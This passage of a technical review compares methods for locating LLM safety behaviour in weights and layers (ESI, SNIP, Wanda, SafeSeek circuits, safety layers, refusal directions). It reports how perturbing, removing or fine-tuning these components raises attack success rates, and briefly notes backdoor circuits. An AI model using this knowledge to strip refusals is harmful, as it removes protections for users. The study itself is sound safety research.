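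$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,s(y)\,]$$

The vector $\theta$ contains all the weights. If each weight $\theta_i$ changes by a small amount $\Delta\theta_i$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the change in expected safety:

$$\Delta S \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\, \Delta\theta_i$$

To score a single weight, researchers have to assume some size for $\Delta\theta_i$. If every weight changes by the same amount, the score is the size of the gradient. If a weight's change is proportional to its value, the score has the same form as SNIP. Qi and colleagues instead use a standard deviation $\sigma(\theta_i)$, which gives

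$$\text{ESI}(\theta_i) = \left| \sigma(\theta_i)\, \frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i} \right|$$

Suppose two weights in the same matrix are 0.001 and 0.05, both have a gradient of 4, and $\sigma$ is 0.02. Multiplying each gradient by its weight gives scores of 0.004 and 0.2, while ESI multiplies by $\sigma$ and gives 0.08 for both. The first pair of scores is right for deletion, because deleting a weight near zero changes almost nothing. But fine-tuning shifts weights without necessarily setting them to zero, and a shift of 0.02 would have the same first-order effect on safety for both weights. Qi and colleagues assume that $\sigma$ approximates the size of such shifts, though the spread of the weights in a matrix need not match how far fine-tuning moves them.

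ESI also replaces the loss on a fixed set of refusals with the safety of whatever the model writes, so a refusal in different words still counts. SNIP takes the absolute value for each prompt and then averages, whereas ESI averages the gradients first. If a weight has gradients of +2 and −2 on two prompts, its average gradient and ESI are both zero, although SNIP could still score it highly. ESI therefore misses weights that make the model safer on some harmful prompts and less safe on others.

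### Which weights does the standard deviation cover?

Qi and colleagues compute $\sigma(\theta_i)$ from one saved copy of the model, which has only one value for each weight. A single value has no standard deviation, so $\sigma(\theta_i)$ must describe the spread of a group of weights, but they don't specify the group. The most natural reading is that each weight gets the standard deviation of its own matrix, because they argue that weights have different distributions in different modules and layers. The group can't be the whole model, because every weight would then have the same $\sigma$ and ESI would rank them by gradient alone.

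On that reading, all the weights in the value matrix of layer 15, for instance, have the same $\sigma$, so only their gradients determine their order. The standard deviation only affects how weights in one matrix rank against weights in another. This matters for any claim about layers, since a layer can score highly just because its weights are more spread out.

### Passing gradients through generated text

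Qi and colleagues measure safety with a judge model, Llama Guard 3 8B, which reads each response and gives the probability that it is safe. It is difficult to get a gradient from this probability back to the weights of the model that wrote the response, because that model picks discrete tokens one at a time. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves every pick the same, so the safety score doesn't change until a slightly larger change suddenly produces a different token.

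Their solution is to replace each token with a weighted mixture of tokens, using a method called Gumbel-Softmax:

$$\tilde{y} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{l + g}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $l$ contains the model's scores for every token, $g$ is random noise that imitates sampling, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose that with the noise included, "Sorry" has a score of 2 and "Sure" has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the mixture is 73% "Sorry" and 27% "Sure". At 0.1, it is more than 99.99% "Sorry", which is nearly the same as picking that token. The shares change smoothly with the scores, so a gradient can pass through them.

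The judge may use a different vocabulary from the model under study. A matrix $M$ of zeros and ones therefore matches each token to the identical token in the judge's vocabulary. By the chain rule, over $N$ responses,

$$\nabla_\theta S \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial P_{\text{safe}}}{\partial \tilde{y}_k} \cdot M \cdot \frac{\partial \tilde{y}_k}{\partial \theta}$$

This estimate leaves out tokens without an exact match, so it should be most reliable when the two models share a vocabulary, as Llama-3 and Llama Guard 3 do. It also gives more influence to responses that the judge is unsure about. If the judge's output is a logistic function of an internal score, its slope is about 25 times steeper at a probability of 0.5 than at 0.99. A well-aligned model clearly refuses most AdvBench requests, so a few borderline responses could largely determine which of the model's weights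 rank highest.

Changing the judge made little difference. Qi and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPTFuzz, a much smaller classifier with a different architecture. Perturbing the top 1% of weights in each judge's ranking produced attack success rates within 3 percentage points of each other in all seven models they compared. The top weights in the two rankings could still differ, since different sets of weights can have similar effects.

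### The perturbation test

To check the ranking, Qi and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the highest-ranked weights and measured ASR on HarmBench. They had computed the scores on AdvBench, so the test prompts were new. For comparison, they perturbed the same share of weights chosen by other methods. The table shows the HarmBench ASR when they perturbed 1% of the weights in one dense model and one MoE model:

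| How the weights were chosen | Llama-3 8B (dense) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 15.3% | 3.2% |
| Random | 15.6% | 3.5% |
| Deactivation neurons | 28.5% | 10.5% |
| Gradient size | 32.4% | 5.8% |
| Wanda | 36.8% | 7.5% |
| SNIP | 37.6% | 9.8% |
| ESI | **59.1%** | **24.2%** |

ESI had the largest effect in all eight models tested. The effect comes mainly from the top of the ranking. In Llama-3 8B, perturbing the top 0.1% by ESI raised the ASR to 42.4%, more than perturbing the top 1% by SNIP did. Perturbing the top 5% by ESI raised it only to 62.0%.

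Qi and colleagues do not report accuracy on ordinary tasks after the perturbation, so the noise may also have damaged the models' general ability. Their measure of ASR makes this less of a concern than in Wei and colleagues' work. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for fully carrying out the harmful request, counted as a success. Nonsense would not score a 5, so the higher ASR shows that the perturbed models could still write coherent answers.

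The comparison with other methods is less secure because Qi and colleagues don't state how much noise each weight received. If they scaled the noise to each matrix's standard deviation, ESI would have a built-in advantage, because it favours weights in the matrices that receive the most noise. If every weight received the same amount, the first-order formula would favour ranking by gradient size, and ESI's lead would be more impressive. SNIP estimates the effect of deleting weights, which doesn't match either way of adding noise.

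The SNIP and Wanda baselines also leave out Wei and colleagues' subtraction of utility weights, so they select many weights that the model needs for all tasks. Perturbing these weights could leave the model unable to carry out a harmful request, and the strict judge would then record a low ASR. ESI doesn't subtract utility weights either, so the comparison of raw scores is fair, but it doesn't show that ESI outperforms Wei and colleagues' full method.

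Adding Gaussian noise also tests the formula behind ESI indirectly. The noise normally averages to zero, so each weight is as likely to move in a direction that improves safety as in one that harms it, and the average first-order change in expected safety is zero. But ASR rose in all eight models, which suggests that much of the rise came from higher-order effects that the formula ignores. The ranking can still be useful, because a weight with a large first-order effect may well have large higher-order effects too. A more direct test would shift weights by known small amounts and compare the predicted and measured changes in safety.

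The random baseline is a weak test of where safety is located because Qi and colleagues drew the random weights evenly from the whole model, while ESI can concentrate its choices in a few matrices. Random weights from those same matrices might also have raised the ASR considerably. If so, the result would support ESI as a guide to which matrices matter, but not to which individual weights do. Chen and colleagues used a stricter control by matching the number of random neurons in each layer.

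A training experiment gives some further support. Qi and colleagues trained 1% of the weights in Llama-3 8B's base model on refusals. The ASR fell from 41.2% to 5.2% when they trained the top 1% by ESI, and to 32.7% when they trained a random 1%. Training every weight brought it to 4.0%. (Elsewhere they give 9.1% instead of 5.2% for what appears to be the same setting.) So training high-ESI weights is an effective way to add refusals. But as Hase and colleagues found for facts, a good place to edit a behavior need not be where the model already produces it.

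### Middle layers in dense models, late layers in MoE models

Qi and colleagues compared layers by adding up the ESI of all the weights in each one. In dense models, the middle layers had the highest totals, and many of the safety-critical weights were in those layers' value matrices and MLPs. In MoE models, the safety-critical weights were mostly in the MLP experts of the late layers.

Modules with more weights tend to have higher summed scores, but size can't explain the result for value matrices. In Llama-3 8B, each layer's value matrix has about 4 million weights, only 2% of the layer's total, while the MLP has about 176 million. If the value matrix stands out in a sum, its weights must have very high scores on average.

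Value matrices may rank highest for reasons that are not specific to safety. Each set of values in Llama-3 8B feeds four attention heads, so a change to one value weight reaches the residual stream by four routes, which can enlarge its gradient. Value weights also affect a head's output more directly than query and key weights do. Both effects would apply to any behaviour that depends on attention. Researchers could test this by replacing the safety score with one for another behaviour, such as politeness, and checking whether the same matrices still rank highest. This control would be worthwhile because Herring and colleagues' top neurons for refusal were concentrated in the same layers as those for a task about capital cities.

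Module size could explain part of the shift towards experts in MoE models. The experts hold about 97% of the weights in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, while the MLP holds about 81% in Llama-3 8B. Routing partly offsets this size advantage, since an expert's weights receive a gradient only from tokens that the model sends to it.

Size can't explain the shift towards late layers, however, because every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has the same number of experts. The late layers must have larger gradients, a larger spread of weights, or both. A larger spread alone would raise their ESI even if they had no more influence on safety, so separate totals for the gradient and the standard deviation would help.

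It's also unclear whether the MoE design causes the shift. The dense models in Qi and colleagues' experiments are from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, while the MoE models are Mixtral and two Qwen3 models, so the two groups differ in training as well as design. A dense Qwen3 model would be a good control. If its safety-critical weights were also in the late layers, the difference would have more to do with Qwen3's training than with the MoE design.

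### Selecting components together

SNIP, Wanda and ESI all score one weight at a time and assume the rest of the model stays the same, so they can miss components whose function other components can take over.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, select a whole set of components at once. They call this set a *circuit*. Its units can be individual weights, neurons, attention heads or layers, and a method can use different units in different parts of the model. Each unit $u$ has a mask $m_u$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the masks together to minimise

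$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{full}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{masked}}\big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_u m_u$$

The first term keeps the masked model's output close to the full model's on the chosen prompts. The second penalises every unit that stays on, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. All the masks begin near 1, so training starts from the full model and turns off units that the behaviour doesn't need.

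A mask of 0.7 would leave a unit partly on, making it unclear whether the unit belongs to the circuit. SafeSeek therefore rounds every mask to 0 or 1 when it runs the model. Rounding would normally block the gradient, so the method ignores the rounding when it updates the masks. A mask of 0.7 counts as 1 when the model runs, but training can still gradually lower it until it rounds to 0.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They report a safety circuit with 3.03% of the attention heads (which would be 31 of 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing the circuit raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general ability. That loss is modest but not negligible for such a small circuit.

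Backup heads remain a difficulty because the penalty favours keeping only one of two interchangeable heads. If that head were removed, the other would still produce the refusal. The high ASR after removal suggests that the reported circuit has few effective backups outside it. In a related experiment on backdoors (hidden behaviours activated by a trigger), Yu and colleagues addressed this problem explicitly by training a second mask for the rest of the model so that it would no longer show the behaviour. Removing the backdoor circuit then cut the attack's success from 100% to 0.4%, but this result partly confirms that the training met its objective.

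SafeSeek applies one penalty to the whole network, so it could in principle show that a circuit lies mostly in certain layers. *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses circuits to choose which weights to edit so that a model refuses more harmful requests of a given kind. It takes the same share of components from every layer, and only from the MLPs' output matrices, so it can't compare layers or show whether attention matters more than the MLPs.

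The scoring method, *EAP-IG*, avoids a weakness of ordinary gradients. When a model is already almost certain to refuse, small changes hardly affect the outcome, so the gradient is close to zero even for components that the refusal depends on. Suppose the probability of refusing is a logistic function of one component's activation, which is 0 on a benign prompt and 8 on a harmful one. At 8, the slope is only 0.0003, but the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1 between the two prompts, an average slope of 0.06. EAP-IG averages the gradient along the path between the benign and harmful states, so it detects influence that the gradient at the harmful prompt would miss.

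The gradients are those of a measure that compares the model's next-token probabilities with typical refusals and typical helpful answers:

$$J = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{refuse}} \,\Vert\, p\big) - D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{comply}} \,\Vert\, p\big)$$

Kasliwal and colleagues describe a larger $J$ as closer to refusal, but in this formula a larger $J$ means further from refusal. The mistake doesn't affect which components they choose, because they rank components by the absolute value of their scores.

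They then changed less than 5% of the model's weights to make it refuse more often. Averaged over six models and five kinds of harm, the edited models refused 62% of harmful prompts and 4% of harmless ones. With a similar edit that was not restricted to a circuit, the models refused 64% and 14%. The restricted edit was almost as effective and caused much less over-refusal. This may be because the circuit contains the right weights, or because a smaller edit disturbs less of the model. Editing the same number of randomly chosen weights would help separate these explanations.

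### Do different prompts lead to the same weights?

If a method finds weights that are responsible for safety in general, it should find roughly the same ones from different sets of harmful prompts. Li, Su and colleagues tested this with ten sets for each method. They measured the overlap as the number of weights (or neurons) that all ten runs selected, divided by the number that at least one run selected. They also repeated the measurement after subtracting the weights that scored highly on harmless prompts. For Llama-2 7B, the results were as follows, with ranges where they tried several cut-offs:

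| Method | Overlap | Overlap after subtracting utility |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Wanda | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| Deactivation neurons | 0.62 | 0.16 |

Li, Su and colleagues conclude that these methods don't reliably identify a stable safety region. However, the low numbers are partly due to a strict measure. Suppose each of ten runs selects 100 weights, 80 common to all the runs and 20 unique to that run. The runs share 80% of their choices, but together they select 280 different weights, so the overlap is only 80/280, or 0.29. The lowest SNIP result could therefore come from runs with a large common core, although the core could also be much smaller if the remaining weights recur in several runs.

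The drop in overlap after subtracting the utility neurons is more informative. Before subtraction, the deactivation neurons seem the most stable of the three, except at some cut-offs where Wanda's overlap is higher. Subtraction lowers the deactivation neurons' overlap by about three quarters, so much of their apparent agreement came from neurons that also matter for ordinary prompts. Wanda's overlap is high because one of the two factors in its score is the size of the weight, which is the same for all prompts.

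The choice of prompts may also have made the methods look more stable than they are. Nine of the ten prompt sets came from the same collection. Li, Su and colleagues added the sets one at a time and measured the overlap of deactivation neurons in Llama-3 8B after subtraction. Adding the last of the nine similar sets reduced the overlap by only 3.3%. When they reversed the order so that the tenth set, from a different source, came last, adding it reduced the overlap by 23.7%.

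They also tried sets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as cybercrime or drugs. For SNIP and Wanda, the more similar two sets were in meaning, the more their selected weights overlapped, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. So these scores seem to pick up some weights involved in processing the subject of a request as well as those involved in refusing it. The correlations were much weaker for deactivation neurons, at 0.12 to 0.28.

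Low overlap between individual weights doesn't rule out agreement about layers. Two runs that select different weights in the value matrix of layer 15 have zero overlap, but they agree on the matrix and the layer. Li, Su and colleagues didn't include ESI in their tests, and Qi and colleagues computed it from AdvBench alone. Recomputing the layer totals with several unrelated sets of harmful prompts would show whether the middle-layer and late-layer patterns come from the models or depend on the prompts.

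## Do hidden-state methods and weight attribution point to the same layers?

For dense models, the two kinds of method roughly agree, since both point to layers around the middle of the network. But few models have results from both, and "middle" can mean quite different layers. For MoE models, Qi and colleagues' ESI scores point to the late layers instead.

The table below counts layers from 0 and refers to the output of each layer. The numbers from Arditi and colleagues are therefore one lower than in their own table. Those from Zhou and colleagues and from Yamaguchi and colleagues are as published, so they could differ by one from the numbering used here.

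| Model | Method | Sense of location | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Zhou and colleagues: logit lens | Reading hidden states | 16–24 of 32 | 0.50–0.75 |
| Llama-2 7B | Arditi and colleagues: refusal direction | Changing hidden states | 13 of 32 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2 7B | Li and colleagues: safety layers | Changing weights | 6–14 of 32 | 0.19–0.44 |
| Llama-3 8B | Arditi and colleagues: refusal direction | Changing hidden states | 11 of 32 | 0.34 |
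| Llama-3 8B | Li and colleagues: safety layers | Changing weights | 6–12 of 32 | 0.19–0.38 |
| Gemma 2B | Arditi and colleagues: refusal direction | Changing hidden states | 9 of 18 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2B | Li and colleagues: safety layers | Changing weights | 6–11 of 18 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Phi-3-mini | Li and colleagues: safety layers | Changing weights | 11–15 of 32 | 0.34–0.47 |
| Dense Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models | Qi and colleagues: ESI | Changing weights (estimated) | "Middle" | No bounds given |
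| Mixtral and two Qwen3 MoE models | Qi and colleagues: ESI | Changing weights (estimated) | "Late" | No bounds given |
| GPT-OSS-20B (MoE) | Yamaguchi and colleagues: refusal direction at the end of the prompt | Changing hidden states | 15 of 24 | 0.63 |

Llama-3 8B is the only model that the Arditi, Li and Qi teams all studied. Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2B have a refusal direction and safety layers but no ESI scores, and Phi-3-mini has only safety layers. The Qwen2.5 models have ESI scores but no published safety layers, although Zhang and colleagues found that the angle gap in Qwen2.5 7B also widens from the middle layers onward.

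### How wide is the middle?

In Llama-3 8B, the safety layers run from layer 6 to layer 12, mostly in the second quarter of the network. Qi and colleagues plot each layer's total ESI and describe the highest totals as being in the middle. If "middle" means the middle half of the network (layers 8 to 23), it includes five of the seven safety layers, but if it means the middle third (layers 11 to 20), it includes only two. Layer 11, the source of Arditi and colleagues' direction, is a safety layer and is in the middle by either definition.

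The methods could also agree for reasons that have little to do with safety. A model has to carry information from the request to the last token whatever the task, and much of this transfer may happen in the middle layers. Son and colleagues found that the directions for safety refusals and for refusals due to lack of knowledge are most alike at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.50. This range includes most of the safety layers in the two Llama models, so these layers may handle refusals of every kind.

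Wei Zhao and colleagues' removal-based definition doesn't fit the pattern, because the layers it identifies in Llama-2 don't overlap with Li and colleagues' safety layers. Two weight-based methods can therefore disagree more than a hidden-state method and a weight-based one.

### Blocks of layers and scattered weights

The safety layers also contain far more weights than the high-ESI set. Each layer of Llama-3 8B has about 218 million weights, so its seven safety layers have about 1.5 billion. The top 1% of weights by ESI is about 80 million, and these can be anywhere in the network. Even if all of them were in the safety layers, they would make up only about 5% of the weights there.

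The kind of weight matters too. Li and colleagues scale or freeze all the matrices in a layer together, so their experiments can't show which matrices are responsible. Qi and colleagues found that many of the critical weights in dense models are in value matrices and MLPs.

These findings are compatible if a few important weights sit inside a block that is otherwise unimportant for safety. The emphasis on value matrices also fits the hidden-state evidence, since these matrices determine what information attention brings to the last token. To test this, researchers could freeze only the value matrices and MLPs of layers 6 to 12 in one fine-tuning run, and only the other matrices in those layers in a second. If the first run preserved refusals almost as well as freezing the whole block, the two methods would agree on much more than approximate depth.

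### Does the late shift in MoE models show up in hidden states?

One of the four reasoning models in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-20B, is an MoE model. Its best refusal direction at the end of the prompt came from a relative depth of 0.63, compared with 0.47 to 0.61 in the three dense models. In the reasoning trace, the depth was 0.79, compared with 0.64 to 0.75. GPT-OSS-20B had the latest direction at both positions, as expected from a late shift. But the direction was only 0.02 and 0.04 deeper than in the next model, and the four models also differ in size and training.

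A depth of 0.63 doesn't contradict Qi and colleagues' result either. A refusal direction at layer 15 shows that later layers can use the signal there, but they still have to turn it into a refusal. ESI scores their weights highly if small changes to them would make the answer less safe. The best layer for reading or changing the signal could therefore be in the middle of an MoE model while the most sensitive weights are near the end.

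Dense Qwen3 models offer a partial check on whether Qwen3's training caused the shift. Siu and colleagues read Qwen3 4B's refusal direction at a relative depth of 0.53. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the best direction at the end of the prompt in Qwen3-8B was at a relative depth of 0.47. Qwen3's training evidently doesn't push the refusal direction into the late layers of dense models, though it could still make the late weights more sensitive.

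Qi and colleagues describe Mixtral as built on the architecture of Mistral 7B, with eight experts in each layer. Mistral 7B is a particularly good comparison because the two models share a developer and most of their design. If ESI peaked in the middle of Mistral 7B and late in Mixtral, the experts would be a likely cause.

Researchers could also test this by running matched harmful and harmless prompts and comparing how often each expert receives the last tokens. If a late expert received 30% of them on harmful prompts and 5% on harmless ones, it might have a specialised role in refusing. Researchers could check by replacing its output on a harmful prompt with its output on the matched harmless one. If the routing is the same for both kinds of prompt, the late experts may score highly only because they help to word every answer.

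### A two-layer network in which the methods disagree

Methods can pick different layers even when each is working correctly. Take a network with one weight per layer, in which the safety of the answer is

$$S = w_2 \, w_1 \, x$$

Here $x$ is the strength of the harm signal in the prompt. Let $x = 1$, $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 2$, and let both weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. The signal is 0.1 after layer 1 and 0.2 after layer 2, so $S = 0.2$. The gradient of $S$ is $w_2 x = 2$ for the first weight and $w_1 x = 0.1$ for the second.

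| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal after the layer | 0.1 | 0.2 | Layer 2 |
| Wanda: weight × input | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | Layer 2 |
| SNIP-style: weight × gradient | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | Tie |
| ESI: standard deviation × gradient | 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 | Layer 1 |
| $S$ after multiplying the weight by 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | Tie |

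A hidden-state method that looks for the strongest signal would select layer 2. ESI would score layer 1 20 times as high as layer 2, because a shift of 0.02 is 20% of $w_1$ but only 1% of $w_2$. Lowering $w_1$ by 0.02 reduces $S$ to 0.16, whereas lowering $w_2$ by the same amount reduces it only to 0.198. The SNIP-style score is the same for both layers because deleting either weight brings $S$ to zero. A probe would not favor either layer, since without noise it could recover $x$ perfectly from both.

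Whether ESI ranks layer 1 higher depends on the assumption that both weights have the same standard deviation. Larger weights usually come from matrices with a larger spread. If the second weight's standard deviation were 0.4, in proportion to its size, ESI would be 0.04 for both layers. The example also leaves out the residual stream, which lets a signal bypass a layer.

The last row of the table is a small version of the scaling test that Li and colleagues used to set the bounds of the safety layers. Multiplying all the weights in a group of layers by $\alpha$ changes each weight by $(\alpha - 1)\theta_i$. To first order, the change in safety is

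$$\Delta S \approx (\alpha - 1) \sum_i \theta_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}$$

This is a sum of SNIP-style terms with their signs kept. Suppose a layer has two weights whose terms are +0.3 and −0.3. Scaling the layer has almost no effect because the terms cancel, but total ESI, which Qi and colleagues use to compare layers, adds up absolute values and so would count both weights. A layer could therefore rank near the top by ESI and fall outside the safety layers without an error in either method.

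The formula is only a guide to Li and colleagues' test, because scaling by 1.2 is not a small change and they counted refusals of harmless questions. Still, it gives reason to expect the safety layers and ESI to differ somewhat on the same model with the same prompts.

### Freezing safety layers or freezing scattered weights

Li and colleagues came closest to comparing the two approaches directly. They fine-tuned aligned models on 1,000 harmless examples, mostly about finance and everyday conversation, while freezing either the safety layers or an equal share of the model's weights selected with Wei and colleagues' method. They then measured the *harmful rate*, the share of 520 harmful requests that the model answered.

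They also froze all the layers before the safety layers, or all the layers after them:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Wei and colleagues' weights frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen | Safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 5.77% | 44.42% | 43.65% | 59.42% | 37.31% | **9.62%** |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.35% | 10.58% | 12.69% | 33.65% | 13.65% | **2.88%** |
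| Gemma 2B | 3.27% | 18.27% | 17.69% | 19.42% | 19.81% | **5.58%** |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.77% | 40.00% | 38.46% | 34.04% | 35.12% | **7.12%** |

Freezing the scattered weights gave almost no protection. The harmful rate rose by an average of 25.3 percentage points across the four models, almost exactly as much as with nothing frozen. Two other fine-tuning sets without openly harmful content gave the same ordering of the three versions in most cases. The models learned the new task about equally well in all three versions, so freezing the safety layers didn't protect refusals simply by preventing the models from learning.

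Li and colleagues suggest that the scattered weights failed because many of them have more to do with understanding language than with safety. A simpler explanation would apply even if Wei and colleagues had chosen exactly the right weights. Suppose an output is the sum of four weights, 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, each with an input of 1. The total is 3, and the first weight contributes the most. If that weight is frozen, fine-tuning can still bring the total to 0 by lowering each of the others by 1. Freezing a whole layer rules this out because the layer still computes the same function, though its input may change.

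This makes the experiment a weak test of where safety is located. Wei and colleagues' method selects the same share of weights from every row, so freezing them leaves most weights in every layer free to change, including in the safety layers. The result suggests that freezing a block works better than freezing scattered weights, but it doesn't show that Wei and colleagues scored the weights wrongly. They had also found in their own experiments that freezing such weights doesn't prevent the damage.

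The last three columns are better evidence about location because they compare one block of layers with another. In Llama-3 8B, the safety layers make up 22% of the network and the layers after them make up 59%. Freezing the later layers still left a harmful rate of 37.31%, so the number of frozen layers can't explain the protection from freezing the safety layers.

In two models, fine-tuning did much more damage with the earlier layers frozen than with nothing frozen, possibly because it had to make larger changes to the remaining layers, which include the safety layers. A fairer comparison would freeze other blocks of the same size, such as layers 13 to 19 in Llama-3 8B. Li and colleagues report that freezing only some of the safety layers protects less well than freezing them all. They regard this as support for the exact bounds, but it may only mean that freezing more of the right region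 helps more. Moving the block by one or two layers would test the bounds directly.

The results for later layers also bear on which layers count as "middle" in Qi and colleagues' work. Freezing layers 13 to 31 in Llama-3 8B didn't prevent most of the damage, even though it would have protected nearly all of the weights with the highest ESI scores if those were mostly in layers 13 to 20. Either a good part of the high-ESI weights are in layers 6 to 12, or protecting them isn't enough when other layers can change freely.

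### When the training data include harmful examples

Freezing the safety layers protects much less well when some of the fine-tuning examples teach the model to answer harmful requests. Li and colleagues added 50, 100 or 200 such examples to 1,000 harmless ones and compared their method with *Lisa*, a defence that limits how far the weights can drift during fine-tuning. The figures are harmful rates:

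| Model | Harmful examples added | Nothing frozen | Lisa | Safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 50 | 26.0% | 20.7% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 100 | 53.7% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 200 | 93.5% | 80.3% | 68.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 50 | 59.4% | 41.9% | 8.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 100 | 90.7% | 61.3% | 23.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 200 | 98.8% | 87.4% | 78.8% |

Freezing the safety layers always worked better than Lisa, but with 200 harmful examples both models still answered most harmful requests. The frozen weights had not changed, so the damage must have come from other layers. Later layers could have stopped responding to the refusal signal, or earlier layers could have changed the input to the safety layers. Keeping the safety layers intact is therefore not enough to make a model refuse harmful requests.

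The same limit appeared in a milder form when preference training rewarded harmful answers. Freezing the safety layers kept the harmful rate between 10.8% and 16.4% across the four models, compared with 26.5% to 41.6% without freezing. This protected the models substantially, but all four were still less safe than before training.

### ESI's preservation test

Qi and colleagues tested whether ESI can also protect refusals during fine-tuning. Their method, *Safety Preserving Adaptation*, trains only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI scores and freezes the other 90%. They fine-tuned three aligned models on sorting news articles by topic, answering medical questions and solving school maths problems. For comparison, they trained a random 10% of the weights. Llama-3 8B gave these results:

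| Task | Weights trained | Task score | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | None | – | 15.0% | 30.5% |
| News | Random 10% | 89.8 | 25.4% | 46.8% |
| News | Lowest 10% by ESI | 90.5 | 15.8% | 32.4% |
| Medicine | Random 10% | 83.9 | 24.1% | 46.2% |
| Medicine | Lowest 10% by ESI | 84.0 | 16.1% | 32.2% |
| Maths | Random 10% | 77.8 | 26.1% | 47.1% |
| Maths | Lowest 10% by ESI | 78.0 | 15.6% | 32.3% |

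Training low-ESI weights can change what a model does on a new task while leaving most of its refusals intact. On news articles, for instance, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.5%, slightly more than with random weights. This suggests that low-ESI weights aren't safe to train only because changing them hardly affects the model.

The abstract slightly understates the loss of safety by putting it within 1%. Across the three models and three tasks, the attack success rate rose by up to 1.1 percentage points on HarmBench and 2.0 on WildJailbreak. These rises are still small compared with those for random weights, which were at least 8.8 points on HarmBench and 15.3 on WildJailbreak.

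A second comparison, *RSN-Tune*, is less informative. Qi and colleagues describe it as training safety-related neurons that don't overlap with those the model needs for general ability. Training these neurons on an unrelated task seems a poor way to protect them, yet it did slightly less damage than training random weights. This raises doubts about whether the neurons matter much for safety.

Qi and colleagues froze all but the lowest-ranked 10% of weights, so the protection could come from the top 1% or from the large group in between. Freezing only the top 1% and training the rest could separate these possibilities. The experiment with Wei and colleagues' weights suggests that freezing such a small and scattered set may well give very little protection.

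### Why the two freezing tests can't be ranked

At first, both methods seem about equally good at preserving safety. For Llama-3 8B, freezing the safety layers prevented 90% of the rise in the harmful rate. Training only low-ESI weights on news articles prevented 92% of the rise on HarmBench and 88% on WildJailbreak.

However, these percentages have different baselines. Li and colleagues compare their method with training the whole model, which raised the harmful rate by 38.7 points. Qi and colleagues compare theirs with training a random tenth of the model, which raised the HarmBench ASR by 10.4 points. Li and colleagues also froze only 22% of the layers, while Qi and colleagues froze 90% of all weights. If freezing more of a model protects it better, ESI had a large advantage, but the model also had to learn the task with far fewer weights.

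The two studies also differ in how they trained their models and measured safety. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B for three passes through 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.0001. Qi and colleagues used one-fifth of that rate, with one pass through 4,000 examples for two of their tasks and two passes through 2,000 for the third. Li and colleagues counted every request the model was willing to answer, whereas Qi and colleagues counted only answers that fully carried out the request.

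For a fair comparison, researchers could fine-tune copies of Llama-3 8B on the same data, freezing layers 6 to 12 in one copy and the weights with the highest ESI scores in another, about 1.5 billion weights each. They should also test freezing a block of seven other layers and a random set of weights of the same size. If freezing the safety layers preserved safety better than freezing the ESI weights, it would still be unclear whether those layers were the better location or whether any frozen block is harder for fine-tuning to compensate for. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could freeze the seven whole layers with the highest total ESI scores.

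### A good place to edit

Successful edits don't prove where safety is located. Hase and colleagues' editing experiments with GPT-J and the unlearning result cited in *LACUNA* both give reason for caution.

Training for safety gives a similar result. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama-3 8B base model on refusals with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices and doesn't select weights for their role in safety. The model's ASR on HarmBench fell from 41.2% to 18.4%. Training the top 1% of weights by ESI produced a larger drop, but the LoRA result shows that a model can learn many refusals even when training doesn't target those weights.

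Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, provide an even clearer case. Their method, *Rank-One Safety Injection* (ROSI), finds a direction in the hidden states and then writes it permanently into the weights. They compute a difference in means from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, use a validation set to choose the layer, and scale the result to a unit vector $\hat{s}$. Then they change every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, at every layer:

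$$W' = W + \alpha \, \hat{s} \, \bar{w}^\top$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$. Multiplying $\bar{w}$ by an input gives the average entry of the matrix's original output, so each edited matrix adds $\alpha$ times that average along the safety direction. For example, let $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\hat{s} = (0.6, 0.8)$. If a matrix's original output is (3, 1), the average entry is 2 and the edit adds (0.6, 0.8), which raises the output's projection onto $\hat{s}$ from 2.6 to 3.6.

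The edit can push away from refusal. If the normal output is (−3, 1), the average entry is −1 and the edit adds (−0.3, −0.4), which lowers the projection from −1.0 to −1.5. Abu Shairah and colleagues expect the edit to steer an average input towards refusal, and their results suggest it does so on balance.

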